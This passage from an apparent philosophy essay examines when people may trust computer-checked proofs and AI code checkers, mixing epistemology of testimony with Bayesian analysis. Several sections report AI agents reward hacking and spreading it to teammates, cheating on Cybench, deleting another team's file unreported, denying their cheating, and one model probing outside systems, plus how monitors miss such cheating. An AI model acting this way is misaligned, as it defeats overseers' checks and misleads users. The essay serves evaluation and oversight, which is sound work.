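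Christensen and Kornblith also compare two ways Ben might learn that it is three o'clock. Mary can tell him, or he can look at a clock. In both cases he perceives something that stands for the time by convention, and he forms the belief without consciously reasoning about how reliable his source is. If Mary's word gives him an a priori warrant, it is hard to see why the clock doesn't, or why a biologist's electron microscope doesn't give her a priori beliefs about a virus, and "a priori" would lose its meaning if it covered these cases.

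Christensen and Kornblith also question the example of memory itself. Sophie and Sam both remember that the Vikings reached America before Columbus, and both have forgotten how they learned it. Sophie still remembers it because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course on the Vikings, and Sam because it fits with a crackpot's book which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's isn't. If they are right, memory does more than store results, and what a person has learned from experience can affect the warrant for what she remembers.

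In *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), Malmgren adds that a hearer has a warrant for believing what she was told only if she also has a warrant for believing that she was told it. She knows that she was told it only because she heard it, and this knowledge is part of her reason for believing what was said. Graham replies on Burge's behalf that a hearer can learn that somebody has asserted something by understanding the assertion, and needs perception only to find out who made it. Graham seems right that this was Burge's position, but the hearer still has to hear the words to understand them.

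That is roughly why Burge had given up the a priori claim by 2011, although he still called the warrant for believing what people say "barely empirical". A hearer learns from a speaker only if she gets right what the speaker said, so her belief is reliable partly because she perceives well, whereas a student can reach a sound proof even from a misdrawn diagram. In a review of Burge's collection *Cognition through Understanding*, Begby complains that Burge presented this point as new although Malmgren had explored it in detail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, none of the critics found the specific problem that persuaded Burge.

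The revision applies to printouts too. Someone who misreads "1 configuration failed" as "0 configurations failed" doesn't know the theorem, so knowing it from a computer requires reading the printout accurately. Kai-Yee Wong, who follows Burge's earlier work in defending a priori knowledge through computers, would need a way around this.

But the criticism leaves the default right largely intact. Christensen and Kornblith set aside the general question of whether people may rely on memory, perception and testimony without first showing them to be reliable, and Burge never gave up the view that they may. A person can be entitled to believe what she sees even though the knowledge she gains is plainly empirical, and Appel and Haken could have been entitled to believe their printout in the same way. Tymoczko was probably right that they knew the theorem partly through experience, but it doesn't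 follow that they needed his second premise.

### Programs that nobody can follow

Burge wrote about a computer program whose writers could say what it was doing. Duede and Davey ask what happens when nobody can.

Duede and Davey argue first that a person can't get a priori mathematical knowledge directly from an opaque program. In their example, a mathematician trains a neural network to tell whether four colours are enough for a graph (a network of points and lines). The network makes no mistakes on graphs it hasn't seen before. She then gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, and it classifies them all as four-colourable. The real program tested for reducibility, a more complicated property, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The mathematician may know which graph the network is processing but not how it reaches its classification. She understands the training method, but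 the trained network follows no procedure that she could recognise as her own reasoning. Duede and Davey conclude that she has only inductive grounds for believing the result, since she is generalising from the network's past success.

Such grounds can be good and still fall well short of a proof. Suppose the network had passed 10,000 tests without an error. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with an error rate of 3 in 10,000. If errors were independent, that rate would give about a 42% chance of at least one wrong verdict among 1,834, and a single wrong verdict could mean that a counterexample was missed. The calculation also assumes that the 1,834 cases resemble the test graphs, which they might not.

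An opaque program can still help people find things that they then check for themselves. Duede and Davey describe a search for large cap sets. Here, a cap set is a collection of strings of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, such that no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. A language model repeatedly wrote programs for building such sets, and an ordinary program ran and scored each attempt. The search found a set of 512 strings, while the largest known before had 496. People could confirm that it was a cap set, so they did not have to trust the model.

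Duede and Davey's second claim covers proofs that are too long for people to check. Suppose a language model writes out an enormous proof in a strict format and stores it. A transparent proof checker can then confirm that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that each step follows a standard rule. People understand what the checker is doing in the same way that Appel and Haken understood their program. Duede and Davey conclude that people can know the theorem from the checker's output, even if nobody understands how the model found the proof and nobody could ever read it. If the model outputs a claim to have a proof but can't produce one, people again have only inductive grounds for believing the theorem.

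In a real case of this kind, AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's code library, and Lean's kernel checked them. If Duede and Davey are right, anyone who understands the kernel can be entitled to accept its verdict without knowing anything about the agents' track record.

Their argument raises a puzzle about human experts. They report Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Burge thought that people who believe her have at best inductive grounds. But a pupil who takes her teacher's word for Pythagoras's theorem can't follow the proof either, and Burge counted her as knowing the theorem a priori. One possible difference is that anybody who studies the teacher's proof can check it, whereas nobody can check the genius's. If that is the reason, what matters is that some people can follow the proof, even if the believer can't.

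### Do the tests bring the evidence back in?

Duede and Davey acknowledge that Appel and Haken had to test their program. They say such tests are necessary to establish that a computer can carry out people's reasoning for them, but that once people are confident of this, their only ground for believing the theorem is the transparent procedure. Tymoczko could fairly ask where that confidence comes from, if not from evidence that the program is reliable.

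The tests also weaken the comparison with memory. A person may rely on a lemma she remembers without first testing her memory. But few programmers would believe the first output of a long program, however well they understood its design, because new programs usually contain mistakes.

Someone who wants to defend the entitlement could treat programmers' general knowledge that new code tends to have bugs as a defeater, because it is a reason to doubt this particular program. Successful tests would then defeat that defeater and restore the default right to believe the output, without themselves being the reason to believe it. This seems to me the most natural way to save the argument, but it has a drawback.

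Malmgren points out that Burge allowed a hearer's warrant to be a priori only if she did not rely on empirical evidence to overcome defeaters. Test results are empirical evidence, so the defence keeps the default right to believe the computer's verdict but gives up the claim that the warrant is a priori. Burge's later revision had already put that claim in doubt.

A reductionist will say that a default right isn't worth much if every competent programmer has reason to doubt it. In practice both sides would tell Appel and Haken to test their program. But they needed to learn less from the tests than the mathematician with the neural network does. They already knew that their procedure would give the right answer if the computer carried it out correctly, so they only had to look for mistakes in the code and faults in the machine. Running a separately written program on a different computer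 is a good way to find those, since the two programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The mathematician has no known procedure to compare the network with, so her tests have to show that its verdicts are true.

Most people who believe the four-colour theorem have not studied the program. In a 2009 blog post, *the four color theorem*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton notes that several details of the original proof turned out to be wrong and needed fixing. He tends to believe the proof is correct, but not from first-hand knowledge. He knows Appel's son, who told him about helping with the programming. Lipton's belief therefore rests on testimony from people who understood the program. A developer who has never looked at Lean's kernel is in much the same position when she reads "Proof accepted".

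### What a proof checker does with one step

Suppose that a formal proof contains these lines:

1. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
2. 12 is divisible by 4.
3. So 12 is even.

The proof checker tests whether line 1 has the form "if A, then B", whether line 2 is the same statement as A, and whether line 3 is the same statement as B. All three tests succeed, so it accepts the step. It doesn't need to use the meaning of "even". If line 2 were "12 is divisible by 2", every line would still be true, but the proof checker would reject the step because line 2 would no longer be the same statement as A.

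Lean treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check the step above, the kernel confirms that the function receives a proof of the right statement. To decide whether two statements are the same, the kernel may have to unfold definitions or calculate that 2 + 2 is 4. A person could do each of these operations with a pencil, and a proof of 6.5 million lines only requires more of them.

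It doesn't matter how complicated or unreliable the programs that search for a proof are, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed something similar for the four-colour theorem in a 1986 letter to the *Mathematical Intelligencer*. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs "yes". A proof checker could then check that proof.

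Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, carried out a project of this kind in 2004. He used Coq, a system similar to Lean, to check both the calculations and the mathematics that justifies them. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, he explains that people need to review only the statement of the theorem, and that Coq checks the other 99.8%. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) puts the formal proof at 60,000 lines. If both figures describe the same text, people need to review about 120 lines.

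This answers much of Tymoczko's worry about the original program. Appel and Haken's code did one specialised job, and few people had reason to study it. A proof checker's kernel is the same for every theorem, so many people have reason to look for mistakes in it, and anyone who understands it can apply that understanding to the next proof.

### What acceptance leaves open

Rehmeyer (2008), in *How to (Really) Trust a Mathematical Proof*, reports that some mathematicians and computer scientists expect proof checkers to make fully rigorous mathematics possible. But a proof checker's kernel is still a program and may contain a bug that lets a false statement through. The smaller the kernel, the easier it is for people to find such a bug by reading the code. A user can also run the stored proof through a second proof checker that somebody else wrote.

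When people write the proofs, a bug in the kernel causes harm only if someone's mistake happens to trigger it. AI provers may be riskier because a system that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever the kernel accepts is, in effect, also searching for bugs in the kernel. If getting a false statement accepted is easier than proving a true one, the system may find the bug first. A second proof checker is therefore more valuable for proofs written by machines than for proofs written by people.

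The proof might also assume something that it shouldn't. Lean allows authors to add axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. An author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then use that axiom to prove it in one line, and the kernel would find no faulty step. Lean also has a placeholder for unfinished parts of a proof, which works in much the same way. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, and most ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. But somebody has to ask for the list and recognise any axiom that doesn't belong.

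It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero. This convention is convenient and causes no contradiction, but it may make a statement that contains a division true or false for a reason its author never considered. A statement can also be true because its conditions are impossible to meet. A proof that a library never crashes on files shorter than zero bytes would be correct but useless, because no such files exist.

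Gonthier's readers have to check that his definitions of "map" and "four-colourable" match the ordinary ideas. For Signal, people have to do the same with about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. That is around 0.4% of the length of the proofs, close to Gonthier's 0.2%, but about two hundred times as much to read. The meaning of "secure" is also harder to agree on than the meaning of "four colours". The entitlement that Duede and Davey describe doesn't cover this step, because no proof checker can confirm that a definition captures what somebody had in mind.

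### From the theorem to the library

The proofs that Claude wrote for 123 software libraries show both how much a formal proof can establish and where it stops. They cover every input up to a limit of 64 megabytes. The number of different files within that limit has more than 150 million digits, and a test suite could try only a tiny fraction of them. The limit doesn't affect a developer whose product never accepts a file of more than 10 megabytes, but a developer whose customers open satellite images of several gigabytes gets no guarantee for those files. Both developers see the same verdict from the proof checker.

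The four-colour theorem is about maps in the mathematical sense, so a correct proof is enough to establish it. A software developer, however, wants to know what will happen on real devices, and Claude's proofs are about a modelled RISC-V computer. Someone who understands the proof checker may be entitled to believe that the modelled program never makes a memory error under the stated conditions. To conclude that the same compiled code won't make one on a real RISC-V machine, she must also believe that the processor behaves as the model describes. Because the processor is a manufactured object, engineers can support that belief only by testing chips and comparing them with the model.

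If her product runs on a different kind of processor, the proofs don't cover her code, but they may still give her some reason to think the library is reliable. People and AI systems study the code closely while verifying it, and many memory errors would show up on any processor. This is ordinary inductive evidence, however, and she would have to weigh it as she would a good test record.

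## What would count as good independent reasons to trust an AI checker?

Local reductionists ask for reasons to trust this source, on this matter, now. If the developer reads "I found no memory errors. Approved." from an AI checker, meeting that demand means testing the checker on libraries already known to be sound or to contain memory errors, and counting how often it gets each kind right. The libraries should resemble hers, and the checker should be the version she is using. Marchal and colleagues similarly make demonstrable competence one of their conditions for trusting AI agents.

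Suppose she plants forty memory errors in other libraries and the checker finds thirty-nine. That is a real reason to trust it, but a weaker one than it seems. A checker that flagged every library would have caught all forty, so she also needs to know how often it passes libraries that have no errors. Forty is also a small sample, and at the usual 95% confidence level her result is compatible with a checker that misses up to about 13% of such errors. The errors she plants may also be easier to find than the ones programmers make by accident.

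The libraries should also be new to the checker. If a set of faulty programs is online with its corrections, a model may have seen both in training, and will then do better on that set than on fresh code. Testing firms guard against this. Gray Swan, a security startup, keeps the test items private for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or withheld answers.

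### What a pass is worth

Suppose a large trial has shown that the checker passes 98% of sound libraries and 20% of flawed ones. To work out how far to trust a pass, the developer also needs to know what share of the libraries she submits are flawed. If 10% are flawed, then out of every 1,000 libraries, 882 of the 900 sound ones pass, and so do 20 of the 100 flawed ones. About 98% of the libraries that pass are therefore sound. If half are flawed, 490 sound libraries and 100 flawed ones pass, so only about 83% of those that pass are sound.

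Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of submitted items that are sound, *s* the share of sound items that pass, and *f* the share of flawed items that pass, the probability that a passed item is sound is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table also includes a case in which 60% of flawed items pass, which could happen if whoever produces them has learned to get them past the checker.

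| Share of submitted items that are flawed | Share of flawed items that pass | Sound items that pass, per 1,000 submitted | Flawed items that pass, per 1,000 submitted | Chance that a passed item is sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 882 | 20 | 98% |
| 50% | 20% | 490 | 100 | 83% |
| 10% | 60% | 882 | 60 | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 490 | 300 | 62% |

A single error rate therefore isn't enough to decide how far to trust a pass. The checker behaves identically in the first two rows, but a library that passes is much more likely to be flawed in the second. A library that thousands of companies have used for years may be closer to the first row, and code that an agent wrote an hour ago may be closer to the second.

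A vendor could truthfully advertise that 98% of its checker's approvals are correct even if the checker adds little information. In the first row, 90% of the libraries were sound before anyone checked them, so a program that approved everything would be right 90% of the time. Comparing the pass rates of sound and flawed libraries is more informative. Here a sound library is 4.9 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. If both were equally likely to pass, the developer would learn nothing from a pass, and this was nearly the case for the coding agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions*.

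Vendors can make a pass more trustworthy by making the checker stricter, but it will then reject more sound libraries. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, borrow Alvin Goldman's distinction between the risk of believing falsehoods and the risk of missing truths, and note that people differ in how they want to balance the two. If a stricter checker passed only 5% of flawed libraries but also only 80% of sound ones, a pass would be right about 94% of the time even when half the libraries were flawed. The developer would then needlessly replace or re-examine one in five sound libraries. That extra work may be justified for software in a pacemaker but not for a holiday photo album.

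### When the producer learns to please the checker

Companies often train coding models by rewarding them for work that passes an automatic check. Correct work and flawed work that passes earn the same reward, so training can make a model better at producing both. Its remaining mistakes will then tend to be ones the checker misses. If the developer measured the 20% rate on ordinary programmers' mistakes, that rate no longer applies to this model's mistakes, and the checker is less reliable even though it hasn't changed.

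In the example, the share of flawed items that pass rises to 60%, and a sound item is now only 1.6 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. If half of the items are flawed, more than a third of those that pass are flawed. If only 10% are flawed, a pass raises the chance that an item is sound from 90% to 94%, which hardly justifies running the check.

Repeated attempts can have the same effect without any training. Suppose the checker rejects an agent's flawed code, and the agent rewrites it without removing the fault and resubmits it. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Attempts on the same code are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. The developer sees only the final "Approved", so she should ask how many rejections came before it.

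Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

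Those last two figures show how quickly the share of flawed work can change. A company might test its agents one at a time, find that they hardly ever cheat, and then put them in a team where nearly half do. A checker that catches one agent's cheat may not stop others from cheating. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, apparently because the rejected work still showed them how.

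### How well AI models grade proofs

Researchers have tested AI checkers especially carefully on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared an AI grader with human graders on 600 items from six branches of mathematics. The AI grader checked each item eight times and accepted only the items in which it never found an error. The human graders rejected 8.7% of the items it accepted.

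This 8.7% is the share of accepted items that were flawed, whereas the 20% in the example is the share of flawed items that were accepted. About half of the items were flawed, and the grader accepted about 42% of the whole collection. These figures imply that it accepted roughly 7% of the flawed items and 80% of the sound ones, which is a good result. But if nine in ten items had been flawed, as they might be if a weak model had written them, only a little over half of its acceptances would have been right at the same rates.

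The eight votes were more informative than a single verdict. Humans accepted 91.3% of the items with eight favourable votes but only 68.4% of those with seven. A developer who runs an AI checker once and reads "Approved" can't tell whether her library would get all eight votes or only seven. Running it eight times costs more, but one dissenting review would be a good reason to look again.

These rates are measured against human verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had three AI judges assess 1,000 solutions and passed a solution only if all three did. The result differed from the human grader's verdict on 121 solutions, passing 45 that the human failed and failing 76 that the human passed. Another model then reviewed 40 of the disputed solutions without being told which verdict was the human's. It agreed with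 the human on 22 and with the AI judges on 18. This review doesn't settle who was right, but the near-even split suggests that many of the cases were hard to call.

Some of the disputes came from the marking scale. In 32 of the 45 false passes, the human had given a 4 or a 5, but the AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A judge that found a proof mostly right but incomplete had to round to 1 or 6, and 6 was a pass. A checker that can return only "Approved" or "Rejected" has to round in the same way.

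AI graders can also be too strict. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants who marked students' proofs. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. When the humans disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The model often found the errors but treated them as more serious than the humans did. It also required students to spell out more of their reasoning, and sometimes marked them down for using a different approach from the instructor's. A pass from such a grader is stronger evidence that a proof is good than a pass from a lenient grader, but a low mark is weaker evidence that the proof is bad.

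Overall scores can conceal this kind of disagreement. In *GTBench* (2026), which tests models on graph theory, an AI judge rated 82% of GPT-5's graduate-level proofs correct, and human experts rated 81% correct. If there were 100 proofs, the judge and the experts could have disagreed about only one, or about as many as 37 if they rejected entirely different proofs. They did differ on some topics about which kind of error was most common, and *GTBench* suggests that the judge has trouble detecting subtle mistakes about definitions. The two totals nearly matched only for GPT-5, so the judge's accuracy seems to depend partly on which model wrote the proofs.

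*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them worth a known number of points. Two experts graded the 48 altered solutions. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large differences count more than small ones. None of the language models tested did as well. The set is small, and planted errors may differ from those students make when they believe their proofs are right.

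Anyone counting errors must first decide what counts as one. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which collects expert grades for university-level proofs, gives 0.25 to a proof with a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 to one with a slip in the exposition. Moving the pass mark from 0.5 to 1 would fail every proof with a slip, which would change a grader's error rates even if the grader stayed the same. Likewise, if a library misuses memory only when the computer has almost none left, the developer must decide whether that makes it flawed before she scores the checker on it.

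A checker can also reject a flawed item for the wrong reason. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested a checker on research papers whose authors had acknowledged an error, and gave it credit if it pointed to the same place as the author or to somewhere inside it. If the author said only that Theorem 1 was wrong, and the mistake was in Proposition 1.2, the checker could get credit for objecting to Proposition 1.1. When the developer tests a checker on a faulty library, she should therefore check that it flagged the fault she planted and not a harmless line nearby.

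### Checking the work of agents

People can misread a program's verdict even when it is correct. In Cybench, a cybersecurity test, an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. A program passes the agent if its answer matches the flag. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 leading models. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. A correct flag was therefore poor evidence that a model could do the work.

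Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by the US standards agency NIST, which found it in 0.3% of logs, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the gap comes from what each audit counted. Kouremetis's figure is about 15% when measured against all runs instead of only successful ones, which is still fifty times NIST's. The audits also covered different models and detected cheating differently.

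NIST used an AI tool to read the transcripts, and people confirmed every successful cheat that the tool reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed others, so the figures include only the cheats it detected. Reviewing only what a checker flags shows how often it raises a false alarm, but not what it misses. To find that out, people have to look at items it passed or give it items they already know are bad.

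Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure both kinds of error. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI revised its AI monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on cases people had already identified. This is much closer to what a local reductionist wants. But the cases people found by hand may have been the more obvious ones, in which case the monitor misses more than the test suggests. AISI treats its results as a lower bound.

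*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, without relying on human inspection or AI judges. This gives researchers many runs in which they know whether the agent used a planted cheat, though an agent might still find a way to cheat that nobody planted.

A checker may also be more lenient with its own work. If a model wrote a library on a mistaken assumption, it may well make the same assumption when it reviews the library. A good record on other people's code wouldn't reveal this. To test for it, the developer would have to give the checker flawed libraries by the same model and by other authors, with similar faults, and compare the share of each that it passed. Suppose it passed 20% of the others' flawed libraries but 35% of its own. If half the libraries were flawed, a pass would be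 right about 74% of the time on its own work, compared with 83% on the others'. Kerner's survey showed that many organisations have agents review their own code.

### Cheating rates and false reports of checks

Gray Swan's tracker, which launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and then finished without reporting the deletion.

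Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, but small gaps may mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

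These facts are about agents that produce work and don't show how well any model checks work. They can still help the developer estimate how much of what she submits is flawed. If the share of flawed work equals the cheating rate, a pass from the checker in the example would be right 99.8% of the time for work by GPT-6.2 Astra and 74% of the time for work by Gemini 3.8 Flash. That assumption is rough because honest agents also make mistakes, and agents may have more or fewer chances to cheat on her tasks than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

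The developer might ask an agent whether it cheated. AISI tested this with models that had attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model described the action accurately but said the rules allowed it, perhaps because it had misunderstood them. Reading the models' written reasoning wasn't reliable either, since they often cheated without mentioning it there.

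"I ran the checks and they passed" is a self-report of the same kind. Existing figures don't show how often such reports are false, because Yang and colleagues' breakdown by type covers only errors that users noticed and objected to, and the agents in *AgentSWE* were building other agents, an unusual task.

However, it is much easier to build a good record for this kind of report than for a code review. Somebody has to study a library to learn whether it is free of memory errors, but a program can check whether an agent ran a test suite by searching the log for the command and reading the result. A company could do that for every report its agents write and know within a week how often the reports are false. It could also show the developer the result from the log instead of the agent's report.

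### How often models guess

A checker that cannot tell whether code is safe should say so. Artificial Analysis measures a related behaviour with a test of factual knowledge. At launch, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalised a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Its "hallucination rate" is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the right answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported a rate of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A month later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

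The rate is the share of guesses among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, which made it wrong on about 5% of all questions. About 93% of the answers it gave were right. A model that knew just as much but guessed on half of the remaining questions would be right in about 73% of the answers it gave, so a user could rely far more on an answer from Gemini 4 Carbon.

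Likewise, two AI checkers could be equally good at finding memory errors, but one might admit that it can't assess a complicated part of the library while the other approves it anyway. The guessing rates don't show which models would approve code they can't assess, because the test asks for facts from memory, whereas a reviewer has the code in front of it and may be able to run it. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than most models but cheats least in Gray Swan's tests, so a model can do poorly on one kind of honesty test and well on another.

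The developer can test directly whether the checker guesses. She could remove half the files from a library, including the ones that handle memory, and ask the checker whether the library is free of memory errors. The only good answer is that the remaining files aren't enough to tell. If the checker approves the library, she knows that it sometimes outputs "Approved" without the evidence it needs.

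### Reliable on what, in which version, under what pressure?

These error rates are averages over some group of cases, and the developer's library belongs to many groups. It is a piece of software, an image decoder and perhaps the work of an AI agent. A checker can have a different error rate for each group. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem.

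Suppose the checker has missed the flaws in 5% of 2,000 flawed libraries of all sorts, 9 of 60 flawed image decoders, and 3 of 8 flawed image decoders written by agents. If half of the libraries she submits are flawed and 98% of sound ones pass, a pass would be right about 95%, 87% or 72% of the time, depending on which record she uses. The last group most closely resembles her library, but it has only eight cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The first group gives a precise estimate, but for libraries in general rather than ones like hers. The middle group may be the best compromise, but she can't derive that choice from the rules of probability. She has to judge which differences between libraries affect what the checker detects, and with an opaque model nobody knows that in advance.

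Real measurements raise the same problem. The textbook grader's false acceptance rate ranged from 6.8% in mathematical analysis to 11.4% in differential geometry. The grader might be worse at geometry, but with only 100 items in each subject, the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Someone who wants to check a geometry proof has no clear reason to prefer the geometry figure to the overall 8.7%.

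The version of the model also matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. In November it was back up to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Carbon answered more questions correctly. A newer model can therefore be more capable overall but worse in the respect a user relied on. Part of a change can also come from the test, since Artificial Analysis replaced and corrected some of its questions in October. Many published results on proof grading concern models that companies have since replaced. The newer models are probably better graders, but new tests are needed to measure how much better.

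Pressure is harder to describe than subject or version, but its effects can be just as large. Kouremetis found that stern instructions cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. A record from solvable tasks would not have predicted that. Agents do sometimes get impossible tasks in ordinary work, such as making a test pass when the test is wrong.

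The developer can make the record more relevant to her case by recreating her working conditions in the trial. She would use image decoders of about the same size as hers, partly written by the agents her company uses, and give the checker her usual instructions, including any mention of a deadline. She would need at least several dozen flawed examples to tell a 5% miss rate from a 20% one. If she keeps the examples private, she can run them again whenever the provider changes the model.

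## Can those reasons be gathered without trusting other machines?

To test an AI checker, A, the developer needs libraries she already knows to be sound or flawed. An expert may need days to find out whether a single library misuses memory. If she saves that time by having a second AI model, B, sort the test libraries, she learns how often A agrees with B. She has to trust B's sorting to conclude anything about how often A is right.

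### Coady's circle with machines in it

C. A. J. Coady raised this problem about human informants. Someone who asks Carly whether Bill is honest must then ask who vouches for Carly. Similarly, if the developer tests B against labels from a third model, C, she needs a reason to trust C, and if C's labels came from A, her argument is circular. If A and B approve exactly the same flawed libraries, they will agree on every item, and A's measured error rate will be zero despite these mistakes.

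*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested an AI judge of code quality on 54 items. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. For those 39, the results therefore show only how well the judge agrees with another model, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

Machines also overrule existing labels. *MExAS* (2026) tests whether agents can find every document that fits a description. It took 1,000 results that were wrong according to the original labels and gave them to GPT-6.2 Sol, which judged that the labels were mistaken in 58.5% of cases. That may well be correct, but OpenAI made both the judge and two of the three agents that produced the results. Coding agents now even write verifiers, the programs that decide whether another agent has completed its task. An agent usually checks its code by running tests, but *Veritas* (2026)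 points out that "a verifier has no tests to run".

A cleverer judge would not remove the problem. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) shows this for calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The proof compares two situations in which a model receives the same questions and gives the same answers with the same confidence. The true answers differ, so the model is well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other. A judge that sees only the questions and the model's output must give the same estimate in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one.

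This is a worst-case result. The proof lets the truth vary while everything the judge sees stays the same, so it doesn't show that a judge who knows image decoders well will do badly. But the judge's estimate is only as good as that knowledge, which the developer has to assess in some other way. A longer chain of checkers is less reliable. If each of ten checkers is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Agreement among several models is more useful because different models often catch different errors, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found with research papers. Agreement still cannot reveal an error that all the models miss.

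### Does it help to call B an instrument?

The reductionist condition rules out reasons that ultimately rest on testimony, so it excludes B's labels only if B's verdicts are testimony. If only persons can testify, the developer has just used one device to check another, as a technician checks a pressure gauge against a reference gauge.

B's labels are just as likely to be wrong whether or not B can testify, so denying that it can does not seem to solve the problem. Reductionists exclude testimony because a hearer can't show that a source is reliable by assuming that similar sources are, and this worry applies to AI checkers whatever we call them. Somebody can also test the technician's reference gauge against a column of liquid, whose pressure follows from its height and density, but the developer has no comparable test for B.

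Even ordinary instruments can lead to circular reasoning, as the sociologist Harry Collins found when he studied the search for gravitational waves. Einstein's theory of gravity predicts these waves, but they are extremely weak. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with a large aluminium bar that vibrated when a wave passed. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber claimed about seven peaks a day. Six other experiments found nothing.

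Scientists usually judge whether a detector works by whether it gives the right result. In this case, the right result depended on whether detectable gravitational waves were reaching the Earth, and the only way to find out was to use a detector that worked. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), he recalls concluding that negative results alone did not defeat Weber's claims. Some scientists also had to work hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

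The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives Allan Franklin's reply that the physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's results. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs. They tried his preferred method on their own data and still found no waves. They also sent pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their own method picked up the pulses while Weber's failed to. Weber had made a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had once reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

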